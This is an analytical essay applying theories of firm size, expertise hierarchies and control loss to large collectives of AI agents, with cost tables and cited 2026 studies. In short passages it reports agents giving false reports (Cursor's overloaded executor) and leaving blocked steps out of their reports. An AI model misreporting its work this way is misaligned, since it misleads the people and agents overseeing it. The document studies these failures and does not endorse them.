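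Penrose's limit on how fast a firm can grow depends on experience that newcomers can gain only by working with existing managers. A developer can instead copy an experienced AI planner together with its context, so the copy starts with everything the original has in view about the project, and the original spends no time teaching it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, in some cases more than a thousand, but does not give the useful output per agent. Some of Penrose's limit remains where important knowledge is missing from the project's notes, or where planners cannot find enough worthwhile tasks for new copies. Otherwise, the speed of growth depends mainly on hardware and on how quickly the collective can give each instance the right context. Removing Penrose's limit lets a collective grow faster, but other constraints still determine how large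 it can get.

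## What happens to hierarchies of expertise when expertise can be copied?

Many human organisations give routine work to junior staff and keep their experts for problems that the juniors cannot solve. The economist Luis Garicano explained this arrangement by the cost of learning in a model published in 2000. Copying makes learning far cheaper, so an AI collective might not need a layer of experts. But because the best models cost much more to run, developers and researchers still built teams in 2026 in which cheaper models do most of the work and the best ones help with the rest.

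### Garicano's model

Workers in the model meet problems as they produce. Some are common and easy, others are rare and hard, and nobody knows which kind will come next. A worker who cannot solve a problem can ask an expert, but each question takes some of the expert's time, even if the expert cannot answer it. The most efficient arrangement is usually for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to experts.

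Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom would produce £50,000 of output a year if they could solve every problem. They can already solve 90%, and learning to solve the rest would cost £20,000 a year per person. Teaching all of them would cost £2 million a year and add only £500,000 of output. Training one expert and paying them a salary of £50,000 would cost £70,000 a year and add the same output, provided the expert has time for everyone's questions.

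The number of workers one expert can serve depends on h, the time the expert spends on a question as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem, and p, the share of problems that workers pass up to the expert. While n workers deal with one problem each, they send the expert n × p questions, which take up a fraction h × n × p of the expert's time. The expert is fully occupied when this fraction equals 1, so the span is n = 1/(h × p). If h is 0.1, one expert can serve 100 workers who pass up 10% of their problems, or 1,000 workers who pass up 1%.

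Experts can pass questions up as well. Suppose a million workers pass up 10% of their problems, 1% of all problems go on to a second level, and each expert can handle as many problems as ten workers encounter. The organisation then needs 10,000 experts on the first level and 1,000 on the second. That is 11 experts for every 1,000 workers, and the ratio is the same at any size. Unit costs therefore do not rise as such a hierarchy grows, unless the organisation runs out of people good enough for the upper levels.

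Humans can gain a lot from working in hierarchies. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, applied a later version of the model to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers. They estimate that hierarchies raise the lawyers' output by at least 30%.

### When every worker knows what the expert knows

Training is a fixed cost, so teaching a model to solve hard problems costs very little per copy when there are a million copies. If a copy with this knowledge also costs no more to run than one without it, every instance can have the knowledge and solve hard problems itself. Referring a problem to another instance would only occupy a second instance that knows exactly as much as the first, so the expert layer has no purpose.

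The saving depends on how many experts the organisation had. The firm with 100 workers and one expert gains one more worker. If workers could solve half their problems and each question took half as long as a problem, an expert could serve only four workers, and removing the expert layer would free a fifth of the staff.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add copyable AI agents to Garicano's framework alongside people. People differ in knowledge, while all AI agents have the same fixed level. Firms have at most two layers, workers and the "solvers" who help them. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, and there is more work available than humans and AI agents together can do. No firm uses AI in both layers, because an AI solver would fail on the same problems as an AI worker.

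The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the existing workers, it moves some people from routine work to solving problems. The best human experts then switch to helping AI workers, so the remaining human workers get weaker help. If the AI knows as much as the existing experts, it instead moves people into routine work and helps the least knowledgeable of them. In both cases, the most knowledgeable people gain as long as each question takes little enough of an expert's time, because they can apply their expertise through large teams of cheap AI workers. If questions take longer, these people sometimes lose, and they always lose if the AI can solve everything.

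Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that is not autonomous, which can give advice but cannot do productive work itself. In one of their examples, answering a question takes half as long as attempting a problem, and the AI can solve 85% of problems. Their formulas imply that a person who could solve nothing alone would earn 0.85 units of output with an AI that only advises, but 0.425 with an autonomous one. An autonomous agent could produce 0.85 units by itself, so a firm has to pay that much for its time, and the two workers it advises share the cost. An AI that only advises has no other use, so its help is free. Total output is still higher with autonomous AI, because some computing power stands idle when AI can only advise.

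An AI collective could keep human experts as its top layer, but they might not keep up with its workers. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. With h at 0.1, a human expert could serve 1,000 workers who work at human speed and refer 1% of their problems to the expert. If the workers are 50 times faster, questions arrive 50 times as often, and the same expert can serve only 20 workers. A million of these AI workers would need 50,000 human experts. With 1,000 experts, they could refer only one problem in 5,000.

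### Running costs bring the layers back

The discussion so far has assumed that every copy costs the same to run. Ide and Talamàs extend their model to let several AIs compete. If all need similar amounts of computing, firms use only the most capable one. Firms will use a weaker AI only if it needs much less computing.

Current models differ enough in price for this to matter. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model for simple tasks, costs $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth as much. A task that requires reading 50,000 tokens and writing 10,000 therefore costs 80 cents with Fable and 1 cent with Haiku. A collective could try Haiku first and give Fable only the tasks on which Haiku fails.

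| A million tasks | Cost of Haiku | Cost of Fable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable does everything | none | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Haiku first, 50% passed up | $10,000 | $400,000 | $410,000 |
| Haiku first, 10% passed up | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Haiku first, 1% passed up | $10,000 | $8,000 | $18,000 |

Garicano's firm saves money by teaching the hard problems to only some workers, while this collective does so by sending only some problems to the model that can solve the hard ones. If c is the cheap model's cost per task, C is the expensive model's, and p is the share of tasks the cheap model fails to solve, trying the cheap model first costs c + p × C per task on average. This is less than C whenever the cheap model solves more than a share c/C of the tasks. At a price ratio of 80 to 1, Haiku needs to solve more than 1.25% of them.

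The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. Suppose Haiku fails on 10% of the tasks but half of these failures go unnoticed. The bill falls to $50,000, but 50,000 answers are wrong. If Fable would have got them right, using Fable for everything is cheaper overall once each wrong answer does more than $15 of damage. Layers of cheap and expensive models should therefore work best where a computer can check the result, as Lean does for proofs.

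Asking for advice may also save less than it appears to. When Fable takes over a whole task, h is 1, and one Fable instance can serve ten Haiku workers that each pass up 10% of their tasks. If Fable only writes 1,000 tokens of advice, it can serve more workers. But it may have to read the same 50,000 tokens as the worker before it can give good advice. The reading costs 40 cents and the advice 4 cents, which together is over half the price of doing the whole task.

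The price ratio changes quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and left the price of the largest unchanged, which made the ratio between them about five times as large. In the next generation, GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. Haiku's price per token is five times as high when its input exceeds 100,000 tokens, so Fable then costs only 16 times as much as Haiku. These are selling prices, and a developer that runs a collective on its own hardware may face a different ratio.

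### How well do models pass problems up?

A router is a program that chooses a model for each task, usually before any work begins. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and more than 400,000 test cases. The models had complementary strengths, so an ideal router would have gained a lot. But most methods performed about equally, and several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The methods fell far short of the ideal mainly because they failed to pick models that could have answered correctly. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), which tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, also examines a limit on router accuracy.

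These results also show how AI models differ from the workers in Garicano's theory. Real models do not fit the single scale on which Ide and Talamàs rank everyone, where an expert can solve every problem that a worker can. Passing a problem to a more expensive model sometimes makes the result worse.

A collective can instead let the cheap model start and pass the problem up if it struggles. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested this with a junior and a senior model that wrote code. The senior model solved 54 of the 97 problems that the junior model failed, and failed on the other 43. On average, the junior model was more uncertain about each next token when it was going to fail, but for part of the task this difference disappeared and briefly reversed. The junior model was also confident in some wrong answers and unsure of some hard problems that it got right. The test covered only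 one pair of models.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) kept a cheap model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in control of the task and trained a separate controller, ARIA, to decide when to consult a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARIA made this decision at certain points in a task, based on how far the work had got, whether an error had appeared and whether the stronger model had already helped. It learned from the final results, with a small penalty for each consultation, and was limited to four consultations per task.

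| Test | Cheap model alone | Cheap model with ARIA | Strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 18.0% solved, $11.48 | 48.0% solved, $22.09 | 62.0% solved, $45.90 |
| Command-line tasks | 21.3% solved, $9.76 | 34.7% solved, $24.93 | 51.3% solved, $60.99 |
| Customer service | 72.5% solved, $5.07 | 93.3% solved, $7.77 | 98.3% solved, $22.50 |

In software repair, the pair cost 38% less per solved task than the strong model and 28% less than the cheap model alone, which spent most of its budget on failures. Timing made much of the difference. Consulting about as often but at random moments solved only 28% of the repair tasks, and consulting at every opportunity until the four consultations ran out solved 34%. ARIA made more than half of its consultations just before the agent delivered its work. When the team's own coordinating agent decided whether to consult, it asked less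 than once every two tasks, usually late, and the team solved 29%.

Other ways of combining the two models were less cost-effective. A router that chose a model before the task began solved 30% of the repair tasks and cost slightly more than ARIA. AutoMix, which had the cheap model check its own answers and passed doubtful ones to the strong model, solved 52% but cost $59.68, more than using the strong model for everything.

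ARIA's agents asked for advice about 2.8 times per repair task, much more often than the workers in Garicano's examples. If each consultation took a tenth as long as a task, one adviser could serve fewer than four agents. The agents also did not always use the advice, whereas a worker in Garicano's model always applies a solution once he receives it. Sowietzki and colleagues attribute 58% of the remaining failures in software repair to relevant advice that reached the cheap model but did not change what it did.

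A single model can provide several layers too, because developers can set how much it reasons before it answers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested starting at low effort and moving up. This was at least as successful as always using the highest setting for every model and benchmark, and it cut the median cost by 25% on AIME, a mathematics competition. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, all eight models solved more tasks, but four of them cost more. Models also failed some tasks at high effort that they solved at low effort. Even a collective of identical copies has a reason to sort its problems by difficulty, since computing time is costly and most problems need little of it.

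Mixed teams can save time as well as money. *CHASE* (2026) describes a system that looks for malicious code in shared Python packages. A supervisor with 32 billion parameters plans each investigation, and workers with 8 billion parameters, which run about three times as fast, carry it out. The team took less time than using one large model in every role and produced analysis of comparable quality.

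### Do identical copies still gain from specialising?

Human experts specialise because nobody has time to learn everything. Copies of one model begin with the same knowledge, but a developer can make some of them specialists by fine-tuning them (training them further on examples from one field). *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that copies will specialise in complex skills, because these probably take up many of a model's parameters.

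Fine-tuning a specialist is an economy of scale, because the specialist must do enough work to recover the cost of training it. If a developer spends $1 million fine-tuning a model as cheap as Haiku to replace Fable on one kind of task, and saves 79 cents per task, it recovers the money after about 1.3 million tasks. That takes less than two days for a collective that does a million of these tasks a day, and about three and a half years for a company that does 1,000 a day.

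The developer must also recover the money before a better general model makes the specialist obsolete. According to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, the company has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the older models they are based on. OpenAI sells its own specialised versions, but its legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as the general one, so lower running costs are not a reason to choose it. General models sometimes perform better even in the specialist's own field. Ide and Talamàs cite a comparison in which ChatGPT outperformed BloombergGPT, a model trained on financial data, on various financial tasks. At Cursor, Lin found that the general model GPT-5.2 planned software projects better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for coding.

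Developers can also supply the specialized knowledge as text. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) used another agent's failures to train an adviser that writes advice for each new task, leaving the agent itself unchanged. On a finance benchmark, the advised agent cost 23% more per query than the same agent without advice. It cost 37% less than the agent at high effort, and it scored higher. However, the agent has to read the advice on every call, which it would not have to do if the knowledge were in its weights.

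Limited context gives identical copies a stronger reason to specialise. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with 100,000 tokens of background. An instance of Fable that loaded all ten would fill its million-token context and have no room left to work. Even at the low price for stored text, reading the background would cost 20 cents at every step, compared with 2 cents for an instance that loaded only one part.

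When this instance needs to know something about another part, it can read that part's background itself or ask an instance that already has it in context. Reading costs 80 cents, because the stored version can't be reused when the text comes after the instance's own context. Asking costs about 7 cents if the question and answer are 500 tokens each, including the cost of having the second instance reread its stored background. Garicano's reason for having experts thus applies even between copies with the same weights, except that asking an expert saves the cost of reading rather than the cost of learning.

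An AI collective can add experts much more easily than a human organisation can. If workers refer 20% of problems to experts instead of 10%, an organisation needs twice as many experts. A law firm would have to recruit them or spend years training them, but a collective can, within minutes, move hardware from Haiku to Fable or load a different background into some of its instances.

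## Do orders and reports get distorted in a hierarchy of copies?

One planner can direct only so many workers, so a collective that keeps adding workers eventually needs planners to direct its planners. Orders and reports can lose precision at each level. The total loss depends on how much is lost per level and on the number of levels, which depends on how many subordinates each planner can direct.

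### How many subordinates can one manager direct?

In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to work out how many subordinates a manager can supervise by counting the relationships involved. In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom can deal with each of them alone, or with either while the other is present, and he must also keep in mind what each thinks of the other, which makes six relationships. *Relationship in Organization* (Graicunas, 1937) gives the total for n subordinates as n × (2^(n−1) + n − 1). That is 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five, 222 for six and 24,708 for twelve. He concluded that managers should have no more than five subordinates, and preferably four, unless the work is routine.

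The count overstates the burden because it includes every group that subordinates could form, and counts each group once for every member. Graicunas also gave a minimum count, which rises only from 41 to 78 when a sixth subordinate is added. Both counts give every relationship equal weight, though a manager may never need to think about most of them. Graicunas accepted that a manager could have more subordinates where their work does not interlock. A British general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

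Cursor's browser team was an extreme case of this exception. Its workers had no contact with each other, so a planner with 12 tasks under way had 12 relationships to manage instead of 24,708. Graicunas also argued from a limit of human attention, noting that most people can repeat only about six digits after hearing them once. AI instances do not have this limit, so a span of 100 may be realistic for an AI planner, at least when the tasks are separate.

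### Williamson's model of control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each manager directs s subordinates and that only a fraction a of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims. In a hierarchy with n levels, counting the top manager and the production workers, orders take n − 1 steps to reach the s^(n−1) production workers. Each step multiplies the number of workers by s and the useful fraction of their work by a, so effective output is proportional to (a × s)^(n−1).

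A million workers are six steps from the top if each manager supervises 10, and three steps if each supervises 100. The table shows how much of their work still serves the aims set at the top.

| Share preserved at each step | Span of 10, six steps | Span of 100, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 97% |
| 0.999 | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The wider span also reduces the number of managers from 111,111 to 10,101. But each manager can then give each subordinate less attention, which may lower a. If each step loses 10% with a span of 10, the wider span preserves more of the work only if each of its steps loses less than 19%.

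Control loss limits a firm's size only when it outweighs what another level of workers would add. Suppose everyone costs £50,000 a year, and a worker would produce £100,000 if all their effort served the top. If the span is 10 and a is 0.9, the firm is most profitable with 100,000 workers and would lose money with a million. If a is 0.95, the most profitable size is 100 billion workers. If a is 0.99, it is 10^58 workers, more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so something else would stop the firm's growth long before control loss did.

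Williamson took the idea of cumulative loss from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories or drawings along a chain. After 18 people had each copied the previous person's version, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. Williamson also argued that as a firm grows, its top manager has to give up detail about each part to keep an overview of the whole. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his view that control loss "will exist even if the objectives are perfectly consonant".

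Four things can lower a. Employees may shirk or misunderstand their orders. They may put their careers first, for instance by hiding bad news or, as Graicunas observed, by seeking direct access to the top because it helps them advance. And a manager who summarises ten reports in one has to leave out most of their contents. A shared goal removes shirking and career interests, but not misunderstanding or the losses from summaries. If shirking and career interests cause 60% of the loss, a shared goal raises a from 0.90 to 0.96. A million workers with a span of 10 would then deliver 78% of their potential, up from 53%.

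Agents with no career to protect can still send false reports, as Cursor's overloaded executor did, and a superior who believes one is misled regardless of its cause.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that every organisation eventually loses control, even if its members are honest and obedient. In their simulation, a manager with a slightly wrong picture asks slightly wrong questions, gets less useful answers and so has a worse picture the next time. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs. The collapse depended on their assumption that answers deteriorate more than proportionally as questions get worse. In an earlier version where answers deteriorated proportionally, control varied but did not collapse. Managers who can read their workers' records directly may notice that their picture is wrong before it gets worse.

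### When does supervision limit size?

Even if workers shirk, the need to supervise them may not limit a firm's size. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) models employees who work only because a supervisor might catch them idling. Supervision does limit the firm's size if employees know in advance when they will be watched, because they then work only at those times. Getting ten people to work half of each week would take five person-weeks of supervision every week. The supervisors need just as much watching themselves, and the burden eventually reaches the owner, who has only one week of time to give each week.

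Random checks remove this limit. One supervisor can watch each of ten people a tenth of the time, and all ten keep working because none knows when the check will come. The owner can supervise ten supervisors in the same way, and the firm can repeat this at every level. In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, Mookherjee (2009) explains that if the owner earns more by supervising one layer of workers than by working alone, profit grows without limit as the firm adds layers. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, saying it depends on special assumptions, but Mookherjee describes later models with more realistic supervision that also found no limit.

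Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combines this approach with Williamson's. In Qian's model, output depends on the product of the efforts of everyone in the chain of command. If no wage can induce people to work all the time, every new level multiplies output by another number below one, and the losses eventually limit the firm's size. If people can only work fully or not at all, the firm makes everyone work fully, and its size again has no limit. Mookherjee objects that Qian does not explain why a manager's idleness should reduce output by more than its effect on the subordinates' own work.

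Control loss limits the size of a hierarchy only if the losses at different levels multiply. Copies with a shared goal don't shirk, but errors in their messages can still multiply if the copies at each level know only what those at the next level tell them. If planners can instead inspect any worker's output at random, an error at one level need not reach the next.

### What do AI agents lose when they pass messages on?

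*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies arithmetic like Williamson's to AI agents. If each handoff loses 3% of the original intent, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, but several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured actual losses.

Computers can forward an order unchanged, which completely avoids one kind of loss. Sending the top planner's 1,000-token order to a million instances of Fable 5.2 would cost $8,000 at the full price for reading, or about $200 at the price for stored text. But the planners in between still have to turn the order into specific tasks, and they may misinterpret it. At Cursor, Lin found that an instruction to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 tasks produced much more ambitious plans. He had also taken for granted that the browser should run reasonably fast, but the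 agents did not balance speed against their other goals until he gave them explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

When agents have to reword a message, the loss depends heavily on the model. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave agents short briefs, each containing twelve facts such as names, quantities and deadlines. Each agent saw only the previous agent's version and rewrote the whole brief. After six rewrites, a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, equivalent to losing less than half a percent per step. Most of that loss came from the first rewrite. When Zeng told the strong model to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exactly, it lost nothing. A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved only 61% to 82% of the facts, equivalent to losing 3% to 8% per step.

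The agents did not correct errors. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along some of the weak model's chains, and the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. The change did not noticeably damage the other facts. No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the message gave the right one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that at least one agent in a chain check its information against an independent source.

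These experiments may make ordinary communication look too reliable, because Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete message. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may inflate measured accuracy. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that text became distorted as models repeatedly translated it, though restrictive instructions and less random word choice reduced the effect. Zeng cites work by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Zeng attributes such collapses to each stage having to transform the content, as planners do, and not just repeat it.

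*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates how often agents misunderstand the tasks they receive. It used 1,012 records of agent teams with labelled failures and found that about one brief in sixteen led to work that missed its purpose. If the same rate held at every step of Williamson's hierarchy, a million workers would deliver 69% of their potential with a span of 10 and 83% with a span of 100. The true loss is probably smaller, because failing teams exchange more messages, which distorts the estimate, and work that misses its purpose is often still of some use. The estimate also rests mainly on one system for running agents.

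### Summaries of summaries

Reports going up the hierarchy have to be shorter than the work they describe. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the resulting loss with 56 small games whose rules the agents had to discover. A 300-character note could state all the rules of a game, and agents given such a note by the game's designer nearly always did well. Liu then had eight agents play one round each, each leaving a 300-character note for the next, and compared them with a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

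Liu found the cause by changing what the agents could read. The table shows average scores for GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four rounds of the ten games in which it lost most.

| Arrangement | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each note based on the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| Each note based on the full record of all earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| No notes, and each new agent reads the full record | 4.29 |
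| One agent plays every round | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not lower the score, which suggests that an agent can use another's experience as well as its own if it can read all of it. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each summary from the previous summary lowered it by another 1.82 points, which was 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for a weaker model, which was also worse at summarising a full record. Asking for evidence, revisions of the earlier note or a list of open questions recovered little of the loss.

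The notes contained few false statements about the rules. Their main fault was leaving out rules that an agent could discover only by comparing several rounds. No agent saw enough to work out such a rule or knew which observations a later agent would need. Similarly, ten workers in a hierarchy could each see one odd result and not think it worth reporting, so their planner would never see the pattern. Liu tested successive agents in small artificial games, not levels of management, and does not claim that losses in real work would be as large.

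Agents also leave out failures that their superiors need to know about. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. The agent did not report this, and the agent in charge kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Full records are cheap to store but expensive to read. If a planner has 100 workers and each leaves a record of 50,000 tokens, reading all 5 million tokens with Fable 5.2 would cost $40 and fill its context five times. Reading a 500-token report from each worker would cost 40 cents in total. Planners therefore have to choose which records to open, and good reports can help them do so.

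Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give the example of a service centre that can handle eleven of twelve appointments itself and needs an outside provider for the last. An agent could report whether one particular provider is available or whether any provider is, and both reports would be equally short and accurate. If the coordinator learns that the particular provider is available, it can settle the matter at once. If it learns only that some provider is available, it knows which record to open but not the provider's name, which it cannot work out by thinking longer about the report. This limits what a firm could gain from the vast budget for thinking at the top that Patel imagines, unless the firm spends some of the money on reading the original records.

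Levels of management also protect the top planner from errors. He's paper notes that the top planner's context lasts for the whole project, so a mistake that enters it tends to stay. If workers produce a million findings, a planner without intermediate levels must read all of them, while one at the top of four levels reads about 32 summaries. In He's model, the best number of levels is two for 100 findings and only four for a million. The model exaggerates both sides of this trade-off, because it treats any error in the top planner's context as a complete failure and counts a finding as lost even if an agent rightly ignored it. In practice, only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions with two commercial coding agents involved any delegation, and no subordinate agent created subordinates of its own.

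### Why can't a large firm do everything small firms do?

Williamson later posed a puzzle about the limits of firms, which Foss (2006) discusses in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*. Suppose a large firm buys many small ones, lets them run as before and intervenes only when it expects a net gain. The large firm should do as well as the small firms when it leaves them alone and better when it intervenes. One firm could then organise the whole economy, so selective intervention must fail for some reason.

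According to Klein's *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (2010), Williamson usually answers that top managers cannot credibly promise to leave their subordinates alone. For example, headquarters might promise the head of a division a tenth of the profit from a new product. If the product succeeds, headquarters can move it to another division or change how it calculates the profit. The division head expects this and puts in less effort, even if headquarters never interferes.

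A shared goal greatly weakens this answer. Copies that want the project to succeed do not need a share of the profit. The centre has no reason to take credit or resources from them unless doing so helps the project, so it does not need to promise anything. Klein himself prefers to explain the limits of firms with the economist Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation, which a shared goal does not by itself answer.

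The centre must still recognise when intervention would help. If a good intervention gains £10,000 and a bad one costs £30,000, the centre benefits from intervening only if it is right more than three times out of four. *Lost in Delegation* describes an agent that failed at this. Its subordinate, a specialist in factual questions, had correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The agent in charge believed the year was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Neither agent had anything to gain from a wrong answer, and the one in charge could have checked the date in a library catalogue.

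## How fast does the cost of communication grow with numbers?

Even workers who share a goal and report honestly need time to talk, write, read and think. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) treats this as an obstacle separate from conflicting incentives. The total time depends on who has to communicate with whom. If everyone communicates with everyone else, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten workers form 45 pairs and a million form about 5 × 10^11.

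Suppose every instance in a collective sends a separate 100-token message to every other instance once a day. In a team of ten, each instance receives 900 tokens a day, which cost less than a cent to read at Claude Fable 5.2's price. In a collective of a million, each receives 100 million. That is 100 times what Fable can hold in its context, and reading it all would cost $800 a day per instance.

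### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He argued that people who already know the project must spend time training the newcomers, and that a larger team has more pairs of people who need to talk.

Suppose ten people work 40 hours a week and each pair needs an hour a week of conversation. Everyone spends nine hours talking and 31 working, so the team does 310 hours of work a week. With 1,860 hours of work left, it will finish in six weeks. The manager then adds ten people. They spend three weeks in training, during which they produce nothing and each takes up 15 hours a week of an experienced colleague's time. The team does 160 hours of work a week during the training and 420 afterwards, so it finishes after about 6.3 weeks.

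If the ten newcomers were copies of an agent that already had the project in its context, they would need no training, and the team would finish in about 4.4 weeks. Copying removes the training time in Brooks's law but not the time members spend talking to each other. Doubling the team therefore raises its weekly output by only 35%, and no larger team would do better. Thirty members would do 330 hours of work a week, and 40 members would do only 40 hours in total, because each would spend 39 hours talking.

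### How quickly can a hierarchy combine reports?

A hierarchy needs far fewer channels. If each manager can read the reports of 100 subordinates, a million workers are three steps from the top, and the organisation has about a million channels, roughly one per member.

A management hierarchy delays messages and summarizes the information that reaches the top. A message between workers in different branches may have to pass through five managers. If every report is 500 tokens long, the workers write 500 million tokens and the top manager reads 50,000, or one ten-thousandth as much.

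Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, studied how quickly an organisation can turn information into a decision. He modelled managers as processors of limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to decide. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, sets out the model's assumptions. A processor takes in one item per step and adds it to a running result. It can send that result to another processor instantly, and it never makes mistakes. Processors must also be able to combine the items in any grouping, as they can when adding up sales figures or looking for the best of many projects.

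With N items and P processors, each processor first reduces its own N/P items to one result. Half the processors then pass their results to the other half, which take one step to combine them with their own. The processors that received results repeat this process until only one processor is left. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives the total delay as N/P + log₂ P steps when P is a power of two. The second term is the number of times P must be halved to reach one. The table applies the formula to 1,048,576 reports, the power of two closest to a million.

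| Processors | Steps to read the reports | Steps to combine the results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,034 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 15 | 47 |
| 524,288 | 2 | 19 | 21 |

The first thousand processors cut the delay by a factor of about a thousand, but going from 32,768 processors to 524,288, 16 times as many, only roughly halves it. The delay grows very slowly with the size of the collective, since doubling both the reports and the processors adds just one step.

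Radner's arrangement is fast because managers at every level read original reports instead of waiting for their subordinates. The top manager later receives results directly from every lower level, which the telephone company AT&T called skip-level reporting. In a flat hierarchy, 1,024 managers would each read 1,024 reports, and their one superior would then need another 1,024 steps to read their results, for a total of 2,048. Radner's arrangement needs about half as many steps and one fewer manager.

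More levels can also improve accuracy. In Schulte and Grüner's model, managers choose the best of many projects by comparing them in pairs, with some chance of discarding the better one each time. If managers get 1% of comparisons wrong, the formula gives a single manager about a 10% chance of picking the best of 1,024 projects. With 512 managers in Radner's arrangement, the chance is 90%, because the best project has to survive only ten comparisons. A single manager who came across it early would have to compare it with hundreds of others.

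This is the opposite of Williamson's control loss, in which every level of the hierarchy weakens control. The results differ because a manager can pass on a winning project whole, and a sales total takes up no more space than the figures added to get it. A planner who combines two pieces of research must either write a longer report or leave something out. Radner's formula therefore gives the shortest delay for information that can be combined without getting longer or losing anything important, and much of what planners need to know can't be combined that way.

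### Specialists and steady streams of information

Radner's arrangement answers a single question fastest, but many organisations receive new information constantly. In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) looked for organisations that handle this information at the lowest cost. Garicano and Prat compare the two aims, speed and low cost, using an example with four items in each set of data.

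| Arrangement | Steps until the result | Total steps worked | A new set can start every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 4 | 4 | 4 steps |
| Two processors, arranged for speed | 3 | 5 | 3 steps |
| Three processors, arranged for a steady stream | 4 | 6 | 2 steps |

With three processors, two read the data and the third only combines their results, so the readers can begin the next set sooner. Each result takes as long as it would with one processor, but the organisation produces twice as many.

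In Bolton and Dewatripont's model, communication takes time because people have to absorb what others send them. People who handle only one kind of information absorb it faster. If a generalist needs ten minutes for a report, a specialist needs six, and passing on the specialist's conclusion takes another three, specialising saves a minute. If passing it on took five minutes, the generalist would be faster. An AI instance makes a similar saving when its context already contains the relevant background, although practice does not make it read faster. Bolton and Dewatripont also conclude that people should delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded themselves. An instance that reads quickly becomes overloaded later than a human manager, so a collective should need fewer managers for the same number of reports.

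### What does faster reading change?

If a human manager needs an hour for each step, the 21 steps in the table take more than two and a half working days. An AI instance that needs ten seconds per step would finish in three and a half minutes. Whether this speed lets the organisation grow depends on how much changes before the steps are finished.

*Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models a head office that allocates resources among shops whose needs keep changing. With n shops, the head office needs 4 + log₂ n periods to gather the data and decide, so with 1,024 shops every decision rests on information 14 periods old. If the firm instead creates 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division can allocate its own share using information only nine periods old. The head office now has to wait for the divisions, so it allocates resources among them using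 information 18 periods old. The extra layer adds about 4% to the calculations.

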